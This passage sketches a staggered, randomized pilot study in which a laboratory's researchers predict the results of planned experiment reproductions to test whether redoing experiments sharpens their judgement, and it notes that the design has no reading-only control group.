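A laboratory that is about to start a checking programme could run a smaller study to test whether taking part improves researchers' judgement at all. Half the researchers, chosen at random, would begin redoing experiments in the first three months, and the rest would begin in the next three. Just before the second group starts, everyone would predict the outcomes of the reproductions already planned for the following month. The programme will produce those outcomes anyway, so the only additional work is making and scoring the predictions.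 This smaller study has no group that spends equal time reading, so it can't show that redoing experiments is better than careful reading.
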